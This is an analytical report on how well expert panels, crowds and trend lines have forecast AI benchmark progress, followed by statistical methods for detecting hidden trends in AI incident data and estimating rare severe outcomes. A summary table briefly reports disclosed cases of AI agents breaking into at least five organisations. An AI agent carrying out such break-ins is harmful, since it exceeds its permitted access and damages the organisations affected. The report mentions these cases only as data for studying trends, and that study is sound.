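Panels of forecasters have often underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, even though they should cope better than trend lines when growth changes. A person can see that a new kind of model has appeared and immediately expect faster progress, whereas a fitted line keeps its old slope until someone refits it. The panels' underestimates did not always come from extending an old trend.

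### A contest on mathematics problems

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The two best known are MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level.

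*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual result was 50.3%, a gain more than seven times as large as expected and roughly the level they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on one that tests whether a system still recognises images altered to fool it.

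Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which explains some of the miss. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He was 90% sure the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. They put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four, even with four more years.

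The MATH result is a weaker example of an outdated trend than it looks. Researchers had tried few models on the benchmark, so the forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. The 50.3% came from a single model, Minerva, whose results appeared on the day the question closed. If they had appeared a day later, the best score at closing would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

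The next year's forecasts were for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that this fell at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, but Steinhardt estimates that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2% at the time.

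### Larger panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with very accurate records on geopolitical questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

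| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Most of those questions concern slow-moving quantities or rare events, so this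 is not a fair test of how well extending trends works for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s current panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, FRI asked the panel to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

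The benchmark's problems change every quarter, and GPT-5.2's score comes from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out under FRI's post that this set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The question resolves on the highest score, so a lower score on a later set can't reverse a lucky result. The forecast was too low by the rules of the question, but the models' underlying ability may have grown less than the scores suggest.

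In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's median with more than seven months of the year left. Naam later took a figure of four hours for the same model from METR's chart, which would exceed all three medians.

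Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months. This is close to METR's long-run rate since 2019. At METR's faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would reach almost 11 hours. (Both rates are for 50% horizons, and 80% horizons could grow differently.)

The same panel's forecasts for a longer horizon, 8 hours, were later than any of METR's trends implied. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching it by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even the slow long-run trend would reach it by August 2027. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that the trend would hold for such long tasks.

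Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to *How well can large language models predict the future* by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its own benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports. This means that the difference between them was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that they are equally good.

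### Forecasts that were too fast

People who already expect rapid progress make different errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual change as a percentage of the median participant's forecast, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means the change was smaller than forecast.

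| Measure | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual change / forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
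| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

(The starting scores include OpenAI's o3 model, although some participants answered before the survey showed its results.)

The median participant's forecast was close on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest. FRI similarly found almost no correlation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. An accurate benchmark forecast is therefore weak evidence that the same person's views about the 2030s are right.

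The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

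The project's overall grade of 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the project's model.

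In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. The project had meanwhile dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the large miss on SWE-bench, so the higher grade doesn't show that progress sped up. The forecast depends heavily on the grade. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the project would expect AI that can replace a company's human programmers in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

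Falling behind the AI 2027 scenario is also not quite the same as a failed forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

The Metaculus crowd also moved its forecast later, by almost 13 months in a year and a half. Its median date for the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 30 May 2027 in December 2024, 21 October 2027 by February 2025, and 23 June 2028 by June 2026.

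Some of this shift would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about the pace of progress. In December 2024, the crowd put a quarter of its probability on dates before the end of October 2025. When those dates passed without a qualifying system, that probability had to move to later dates. A smooth curve through the December 2024 quartiles has a median in late 2029 once every date up to June 2026 is removed. The actual median in June 2026 was more than a year earlier, so the crowd by then expected faster progress than its old forecast implied. However, the passage of time can't explain the shift of almost five months in the first two months, so the crowd probably did become less optimistic then.

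A stronger form of general AI also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car. The Metaculus crowd once moved its date for this form from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A February 2026 copy of the question on Longterm Wiki shows April 2033. Nobody can score these dates yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its calibration against, and that different wordings of the same definition can shift survey dates by 10 to 15 years.

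### Explanations for the misses

When forecasters update too slowly, their forecasts lag behind public information. Hypermind's second MMLU forecast lagged in this way, as did the superforecasters' first answers in FRI's 2022 tournament. Those answers put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had just scored 50%. The superforecasters may have run out of time to consider Minerva's result. FRI has since asked its current panel the same question about AI's impact on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases are small, but it won't be clear until 2040 whether they should have been larger.

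Forecasters who know the latest data can also fit their trend to too long a period. This may explain the panel's time horizon forecast for 2026, which implies the seven-month doubling time even though METR had published evidence of faster recent growth. Cotra, who came third of the 421 participants in the 2025 survey, made a similar error. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that her January forecast of the 50% horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March. But using too long a period can't explain the panel's answers about 8-hour tasks, which are later than even the long-run trend suggests.

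Another possibility is that researchers build benchmarks around skills that AI is about to acquire. MATH is a poor example, since at least one person told Steinhardt's group when it was released that the benchmark was pointless because models were so far from solving it. But scores on new benchmarks do sometimes rise very quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review gives the example of LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster could use such cases as a base rate for new benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, however, was already at 71.7% when the 2025 survey participants overestimated its future score, and some of them had argued that scores would keep climbing quickly until the benchmark was nearly solved.

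The choice of questions matters too, because panels mostly ask about easily scored skills, which tend to improve fastest. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved. Prieto finds that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. A general tendency to underestimate AI would not explain both errors. The choice of skills isn't the whole explanation either, because the revenue forecasts were also too low. Many participants assumed growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew about 4.8-fold from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion.

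Better-designed surveys could distinguish between these explanations. If forecasters stated which trend and period they used, researchers could recalculate each forecast with a shorter period and measure how much the error shrinks. Asking the same question every few months would show whether forecasters keep revising their answers in the same direction, as they would if they updated too slowly. Drawing questions at random from a fixed list of skills, including those developers neglect, would show how much of the bias comes from the choice of questions.

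### Why twenty misses are not twenty errors

When twenty benchmark results all exceed a panel's median forecasts, this is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the results were independent. The benchmarks test the same models, and a single advance such as reasoning can raise every score at once. Suppose each result has an even chance of exceeding the median forecast. If the results are independent, all twenty do so about one time in a million. If the errors follow a normal distribution and any two have a correlation of 0.5, all twenty do so 1 time in 21. If the correlation is perfect, they do so half the time.

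A standard formula converts n correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between any two:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twenty forecast errors with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information about a panel's average bias as two independent errors. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much as seven. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability. The healthcare incident question, which depended on news reports, would be a more independent test than a sixth benchmark.

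Dependence between results also affects comparisons between groups. Multiplying the four probabilities from FRI's tournament, as if the results were independent, gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which favours the experts' view by 65 to 1. If one cause produced all four results, the probability of seeing them together could be as high as that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The results would then favour the experts' view by less than 4 to 1.

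Adding more people to a panel doesn't remove errors that most of its members share, such as a wrong doubling time taken from the same chart. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in FRI's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Taking the median cancels much of the disagreement but leaves the shared errors. Surprises several years apart are better evidence of a lasting bias than surprises that arrive together. Minerva in 2022 and Mythos Preview in 2026 both exceeded what most forecasters expected, and they probably had less in common than the scores on ten benchmarks that rose together when reasoning models arrived.

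## Detecting and modelling a slow change that the total hides

Expert panels and fitted trend lines can both fail because they start from a figure that averages over parts changing at different speeds. Most of the totals and averages in the cases so far hid such a difference.

| Case | Quantity counted | Measure of exposure | Hidden change and its direction | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
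| AI incidents | Incidents in the news | None in the forecast | Up: malicious use grew by 113% in 2024, the total by 44% | Separate counts for each risk domain |
| Self-driving tests in California | Incidents in the news | Autonomous miles | Down: Cruise's collisions almost stopped after October 2023 | Mandatory collision reports |
| Waymo | Injury crashes | Driverless miles | Little over time, but the reduction ranges from 65% to 90% by city | Human benchmarks for each city |
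| Deepfakes | Incidents in the news | GitHub stars | Unclear: a rise in 2022 after adjustment, in 2023 in the raw counts | Regression and changepoint detection |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Estimated inadequate responses | Estimated conversations | Down: monthly responses fell from mid-2025 while the yearly total rose | Separate estimates for parts of the year |
| Task length | METR's 50% time horizon | Not applicable | Up: doubling in 89 days since 2024, 196 days since 2019 | Trends fitted to shorter windows |
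| General capability | Record score on Epoch's index | Not applicable | Up: 14 points a year for reasoning models, 6 for others | Separate lines for the two groups |
| Cyber capability | AISI's 80% time horizon | Not applicable | Up: two models far above trend while the general index barely moved | A separate set of cyber tests |
| Agent break-ins | Disclosed cases | Test runs, mostly unpublished | Up: none known on 1 July 2026, at least five organisations affected | Later disclosures |
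| Expert panels | Benchmark results against forecasts | Not applicable | Partly, up: the 2026 forecast matched an outdated doubling time | Comparison with past trends |

In most of these cases, additional data, such as mandatory crash reports or separate cyber tests, revealed the change, while a more sophisticated model of the same total rarely did. The cases are not a random sample, so they don't show how often totals are misleading.

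### Mix, rate and measurement

The trend in a total can change because the mix of groups shifts, the rate within a group changes, or the method of measurement changes. The acceleration in Epoch's index, for example, comes largely from a shift towards reasoning models. To check for such a shift, a forecaster can recalculate the latest growth rate using the groups' earlier shares. If the acceleration disappears, the change in mix explains it.

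The estimated fall in inadequate chatbot responses is a change of rate within a group, but dividing the data more finely might change that description. For example, if the data shifted away from companion platforms, part of the fall would be due to a change in the mix of platforms. No statistical test can separate the two effects without separate figures for the platforms.

Changes in measurement are the hardest to rule out. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, argues that the rise in reported incidents, from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, is a sign that the capacity for safety assurance is falling further behind the pace of deployment. The rise is far too large to be chance, since a Poisson model puts growth at 56% a year, with a 95% interval of 42% to 71%. But growing use or more thorough reporting could produce the same counts even if safety assurance kept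 up with deployment.

Mengesha and colleagues consider incident databases a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if a database overcounts some incidents. But a database that undercounts shows the right trend only if it misses the same share of events every year. Aviation has the same problem, despite its long experience with incident reporting. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA warns that its voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

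A constant method of analysis can still produce a false trend if the inputs change. The Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* cites reanalysis projects, which process weather observations with one unchanging model. The mix of observations still changes over time, and the resulting jumps can look like a significant trend. The best safeguard is to apply the old and new methods to the same cases, as METR did when it revised its tasks.

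### Why slow drifts go unnoticed

A forecaster can have a complete record and still miss a drift, because chance moves small counts so much. Suppose that events follow a Poisson model with an average of m a year, and that the forecaster fits a constant growth rate to T yearly counts. The variance of a fitted slope is the noise in each point divided by the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle of the period. The noise in the logarithm of a count is about 1/m, and the sum is T(T² − 1)/12, so

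variance of estimated log growth rate ≈ 12 / (m × T × (T² − 1))

For an 80% chance of detecting growth in a standard test at the 5% level, the true log growth rate must be 2.8 times its standard error (the square root of this variance). Growth of 10% a year is 0.095 in logarithms, which gives the following results:

| Average events per year | Years needed | Events by then | Rise in the yearly rate by then | Years needed if counts vary more (α = 0.05) |
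|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.5-fold | 9 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 | 3.1-fold | 14 |
| 1 | 22 | 22 | 7.4-fold | 23 |

A harm that occurs about once a year could therefore become seven times as frequent before a forecaster had a good chance of detecting the growth. The formula slightly underestimates long waits, because growth concentrates events in the later years. Allowing for this adds about two years to the 22. The last column uses a negative binomial model, in which the noise is 1/m + α. This makes little difference for rare events but nearly doubles the wait for common ones, because the noise stays above α however large the counts become.

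Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived more general formulas for animal surveys and applied them to the California sea otter. A single aerial count had a typical error of 13%. With one flight a year for five years, researchers would detect growth of 10% a year with a probability of 0.72. A second flight each year would reduce the counting error and raise that probability to 0.95. Trend detection in AI incident records can't be improved as easily, because the number of accidents limits the data even when every accident is recorded.

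Detection takes even longer when the data are autocorrelated, meaning that one year's deviation tends to carry over into the next. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) lists autocorrelation among the main influences on how many years of data are needed to detect a trend. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated slope roughly triples, and detection takes about 19 years instead of the 13 in the table. News coverage that stays high for a year or two after a scandal could produce this kind of correlation.

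Climate researchers face the same difficulty with rare storms. Frei and Schar (2001), in *Detection probability of trends in rare events*, calculated the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold change in frequency in a 100-year record of seasonal counts. It was 0.6 for events that occur every 30 days on average, but only 0.2 for those that occur every 100 days. They stress that a non-significant trend does not mean there is no trend. *Camouflage, Bluff, or Real?*, an information sheet from STARDEX, a European research project on climate extremes, gives examples from simulated 100-year records that average one event every two years. In one record the fitted trend shows the rate more than doubling although the true rate is constant, and in another it shows the rate falling although the true rate doubles.

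When there are very few events, their dates can be more useful than yearly counts. *A Nonparametric Test for Trends in the Occurrence of Rare Events* (López-Díaz, 2003) uses the average position of the events in the series. If five events fall in years 8, 14, 17, 19 and 20 of a 20-year record, their average position is 15.6. Without a trend, the expected average would be 10.5, and a difference at least this large in either direction would arise about 3% of the time. The test doesn't assume a particular growth curve, but it doesn't estimate a growth rate, and having few events still limits its ability to detect a trend.

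Another option is to read the individual reports. Abraham and colleagues tried to date the main changes in self-driving risk in California from news-based incidents alone, by looking at which company was driving where. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023. This worked better than their algorithms did on the same record, although they already knew the industry's history. They caution that the method detects changes in deployment, not in risk per mile. They assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe.

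### A separate trend for every group

The most direct remedy is to fit a separate trend to each kind of harm, each city or each skill. This reveals a fast-growing group early if the group is large enough, but each trend is less precise because it is based on fewer events. If a forecaster divides 100 events a year equally among 20 groups, each group has five, and detecting 10% growth in a group takes 13 years instead of 5.

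Splitting the total into groups also doesn't always improve the forecast of the total. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, argues that any gain comes from using data on the parts, not from forecasting each part separately. An inflation forecaster, for example, should use individual prices to forecast overall inflation directly. For incident totals, a forecaster could calculate the variance of the groups' growth rates and add the acceleration it implies to the total's trend, without publishing seven separate forecasts. A regulator deciding which harm to tackle still needs the separate forecasts.

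### Partial pooling

Partial pooling weights a group's own slope and the common slope by precision, which is one divided by the squared standard error or spread:

pooled slope = (own slope / s² + common slope / τ²) / (1 / s² + 1 / τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's own slope, and τ is the spread of the true slopes across groups. Suppose that a harm's log growth rate is 0.40, or 49% a year, with a standard error of 0.20, and that the average across all harms is 0.10, with a spread of 0.15. The harm's own slope then has a precision of 1/s² = 25 and the common slope has a precision of 1/τ² = 44, so the pooled estimate is (25 × 0.40 + 44 × 0.10) / 69 = 0.21, or 23% a year. Over five years, the harm would grow 7.4-fold at its own rate and 2.8-fold at the pooled rate.

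The forecaster has to estimate the spread of the groups' true slopes from the same data. If the estimated slopes have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a typical standard error of 0.20, subtracting the variance due to chance leaves an estimated standard deviation of √(0.25² − 0.20²), or 0.15, for the true slopes. With only seven risk domains, this estimate is very rough.

The common slope is also uncertain, even with unlimited data on each group, because the groups' slopes differ. *Consequences of ignoring spatial variation in population trend* (2019) lists four kinds of variation that planners of wildlife surveys commonly consider, and differences in trend between sites are not among them. If the groups' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, seven perfectly measured groups would still leave a standard error of 0.057 on the average slope of all such groups. Detecting average growth of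 10% a year with 80% power would take about 20 groups, however long the records.

Pooling also works for rates. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (2020) describes the Poisson-gamma model, in which each place has its own rate and these rates follow a gamma distribution. Researchers have used it widely to predict road crashes. In effect, the model adds imaginary miles, with crashes at the average rate, to each place's record. Waymo had about 7 injury crashes over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, or 0.81 per million miles. If the fleet's overall rate of 0.67 counts as much as 10 million miles of local driving, the estimate for Atlanta becomes (7 + 6.7) / (8.6 + 10), or 0.74. According to the review, such models work poorly on data with very many zeros, and data on rare AI harms typically have many zeros.

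Combining groups can also reveal a trend that none of them shows alone. Fischer and Knutti (2014), in *Detection and quantification of fraction of attributable risk of extremes*, found that local trends in heavy rain and extreme heat were often not significant, but that their distribution across the globe differed clearly from what natural variability would produce. If 20 harms each have an estimated growth rate one standard error above zero, none is significant, but their average is 4.5 of its own standard errors above zero if the errors are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two errors, that figure falls to 2.6.

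### When pooling suppresses the exception

Partial pooling works badly for a group that truly differs from the rest, which is often the group a forecaster most needs to find. The table covers a harm that really doubles every year, like harm B in the two-harm example, among harms that mostly grow by about 10%. It compares two priors, which are assumptions about how the true slopes vary between groups. One is a normal distribution with a spread of 0.15. The other has heavier tails, because nine in ten groups follow that same distribution but one in ten comes from a distribution four times as wide.

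| Counts so far | Standard error of own slope | Growth estimate, normal prior | Growth estimate, heavier-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 | 0.39 | 19% | 24% |
| 10, 20, 40 | 0.16 | 45% | 65% |
| 10, 20, 40, 80 | 0.09 | 72% | 94% |

After the first doubling, both estimates reasonably stay close to the common rate. After the second, the estimate with the normal prior is 58 events for the following year, but 80 occur. A slope so far from the average is almost impossible under that prior, so the estimate attributes much of it to noise. The heavier-tailed prior allows for occasional exceptions, so its estimate moves away from the common rate sooner. It hardly changes the estimates for ordinary groups; the pooled slope of 0.21 in the earlier example becomes 0.22.

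The heavier tail also lets false exceptions through. A cluster of incidents that one editor found by searching, like those from Kosovo, would look like a harm that doubles every year. The forecaster can rarely tell from the data how many groups are exceptional or how far they depart from the rest, and must largely decide this by judgment. Grouping harms by cause beforehand can help, because a new form of voice fraud probably has more in common with other AI fraud than with crashes.

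### Letting the trend change over time

Partial pooling still assumes that each group's growth rate is constant. A time-varying trend model lets both the level and the slope move:

log count = level + noise
next level = level + slope + level shock
next slope = slope + slope shock

Each time a count differs from the forecast, the model divides the error among noise, the level and the slope. Suppose the forecast is 111 events, based on growth of about 11%, and 150 occur. The error is 0.31 in natural logarithms. If the model assigns a fifth of it to the slope, its growth estimate rises to 17%. Unlike the ARIMA model of self-driving incidents, which had no slope, this model can adjust its growth estimate when growth accelerates.

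Letting the slope vary makes long-range forecasts much more uncertain, because every slope shock affects all later years. If the slope typically shifts by 0.05 a year, this alone makes the forecast uncertain by a factor of 1.7 in either direction after five years and by a factor of 5 after ten. Short series also contain little information about how much the slope moves. The best-fitting value for the size of these shifts is often zero, which turns the model back into a fixed trend.

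Such models handle drift better than breaks, and a forecaster seldom knows in advance which will occur. The Bank of England therefore keeps a suite of models. Hendry (2003), in *Forecasting Pitfalls*, points out that when the models' forecasts differ widely, that is a warning that some must be wrong. A forecaster could get the same warning with little extra work by running a fixed and an adaptive trend side by side on incident data.

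### Shorter windows and recent errors

A simpler way to adapt is to drop old data, but the variance formula shows how expensive this is. Since T enters roughly as a cube, halving the window multiplies the variance by about eight and the standard error by almost three. Suppose that log growth was 0.10 for five years and 0.30 for the next five. A line through all ten years gives about 0.21, while a line through the last five is right on average but noisier. The typical errors in the current growth rate are then:

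| Average events per year | Ten-year window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The short window is far better with 100 events a year, but with five the long window gives the smaller error, even though half its data are out of date. No single window therefore suits both a total and its rarest parts. Short windows can also show a trend in the wrong direction. The global temperature record since 1850 shows clear long-term warming but, according to the Climate Data Guide, contains stretches of 10 to 15 years with a falling trend.

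Forecasters can also keep the model and adjust its forecast by its latest error. If last year's count was 20 above the forecast, they add 20 to this year's forecast. Hendry discusses such intercept corrections as a defence against lasting shifts. Adding one error removes the bias from a shift but doubles the variance of the forecast if the errors are otherwise independent, so it helps only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the errors. Adding the average of the last four errors raises the variance by only a quarter and helps if the shift is larger than half the standard deviation, but the forecaster must wait until the shift has affected all four errors.

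In models that build on previous values, measurement errors tend to make successive forecast errors alternate in sign, so Hendry warns that the right correction may be the opposite of the one for a real break. Recent figures can contain large errors when organisations report incidents late. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) found that only 5 of the data breaches that occurred in January 2022 were on record by the end of that month, but 91 were by the end of the year. A forecast corrected with the first figure would have wrongly predicted a collapse in breaches.

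Scaling up early counts is also risky. January's final count was about 18 times its first-month count. February had 10 breaches on record in its first month, so the same multiple would suggest about 180, but its count at the end of the year was 75. A forecaster should wait until a larger share of reports has arrived, or at least widen the interval for recent months.

### False alarms and backtests

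Searching many groups for a change produces false alarms. If no group's growth has changed and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across k independent groups is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 30% for the seven risk domains in the hackathon forecast, 51% for the OECD's 14 themes and 64% for 20 groups. Trying several windows or break dates for each group raises the chance further.

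The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 20 groups, each test must then reach 0.25% instead of 5%. At five events a year, detecting 10% growth then takes 16 years instead of 13. A milder correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This suits a regulator who can investigate ten alarms and accept that one or two will be false. Abraham and colleagues report corrected values of this kind for their tests of deepfake policies. The correction accounts for the number of tests, but a test that rests on one or two events remains unreliable.

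A forecaster can measure the false-alarm rate of a whole procedure by running it on simulated data with constant growth, as was done for Epoch's index. The simulation should include every choice the forecaster made on the real data, such as merging small groups or picking the best penalty.

Backtesting measures how well a method would have forecast the past. A fair backtest uses the data as they stood at the time. According to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, incident counts change continuously, including those for past years. A forecaster who tests a method by predicting 2022 from today's count for 2021 is therefore using reports that nobody had at the end of 2021. The hackathon group tested its model on a single later copy of the data, so its test did not account for these revisions. The weekly snapshots of the AI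 Incident Database would allow a fairer test.

The forecaster must also choose the groups, the window and the prior using only data from years before those used to score the method. Otherwise, the forecaster can pick whichever version happens to fit the scoring years. Scores for individual groups matter as much as the score for the total, because a model can miss a surge in one harm and a fall in another and still get the total right.

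Yearly data provide few tests. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time. A forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts, and rejects the model if five or more outcomes fall outside their intervals, would detect the problem about three times in four and would wrongly reject a well-calibrated model about 4% of the time. At one forecast a year, the forecaster would need 20 years to collect that evidence. Scoring ten harms for two years also gives 20 forecasts, but their errors are unlikely to be independent.

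## How an omitted trend changes the estimate of rare, severe outcomes

Forecasters can test a model of common incidents against later counts, though this may take years. An event expected once in a century is too rare for this test, so its estimated probability depends almost entirely on assumptions about its rate. Forecasters can misjudge a tail probability, the probability of an outcome beyond a high threshold, by leaving out growth in the rate, random variation in the rate, uncertainty about growth, or errors that several groups share. The illustrative calculations below use invented inputs and don't estimate any AI risk.

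### A rising rate

Suppose that a severe event currently has a rate of 1% a year. If events occur independently, the probability of none in a period is e to the power of minus the expected number. When the rate changes over time, the expected number is the integral of the rate over the period:

probability of at least one event = 1 − exp(−∫ rate(t) dt)

If the rate stays at 0.01 a year, its integral over ten years is 0.10, and the probability of at least one event is 9.5%. If the rate starts at 0.01 and grows by 40% a year, it is 0.01 × 1.4^t after t years. Its integral over ten years is then 0.01 × (1.4^10 − 1) / ln 1.4, or 0.83, and the probability is 56%.

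| Yearly growth of the rate (illustrative) | Probability within five years | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 7.8% | 25% |
| 40% | 12% | 56% |
| 60% | 18% | 90% |

If the rate grows 40% a year, about half of the severe outcomes expected over ten years fall in the last two. Ignoring growth therefore makes little difference to a one-year forecast, where the probability is 1.2% with growth and 1.0% without it.

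Nobody can measure the growth rate of an event that has never happened. A forecaster has to estimate it from the growth in milder incidents or in AI use, which assumes that the severe share of incidents stays the same.

### A rate that varies from year to year

Suppose incidents average 100 a year and 146 occur in one year. Under a Poisson model, the standard deviation is 10, so 146 is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a count at least that high is about 1 in 100,000. A negative binomial model lets the underlying rate vary. With a dispersion of 0.04, the variance is 100 + 0.04 × 100², or 500, and the standard deviation is 22.4. The count is then 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of one at least that high is about 1 in 30.

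A planner who wants enough capacity in 99 years out of 100 would prepare for 124 incidents under the Poisson model and about 160 under the negative binomial model. The negative binomial model's larger variance doesn't replace a trend, because it makes unusually low counts more likely as well as unusually high ones.

### Uncertain growth

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to double every 4 months or every 8 months. In two years it grows 64-fold or 8-fold, an average of 36-fold. A forecaster who uses the mean doubling time of 6 months predicts only 16-fold growth.

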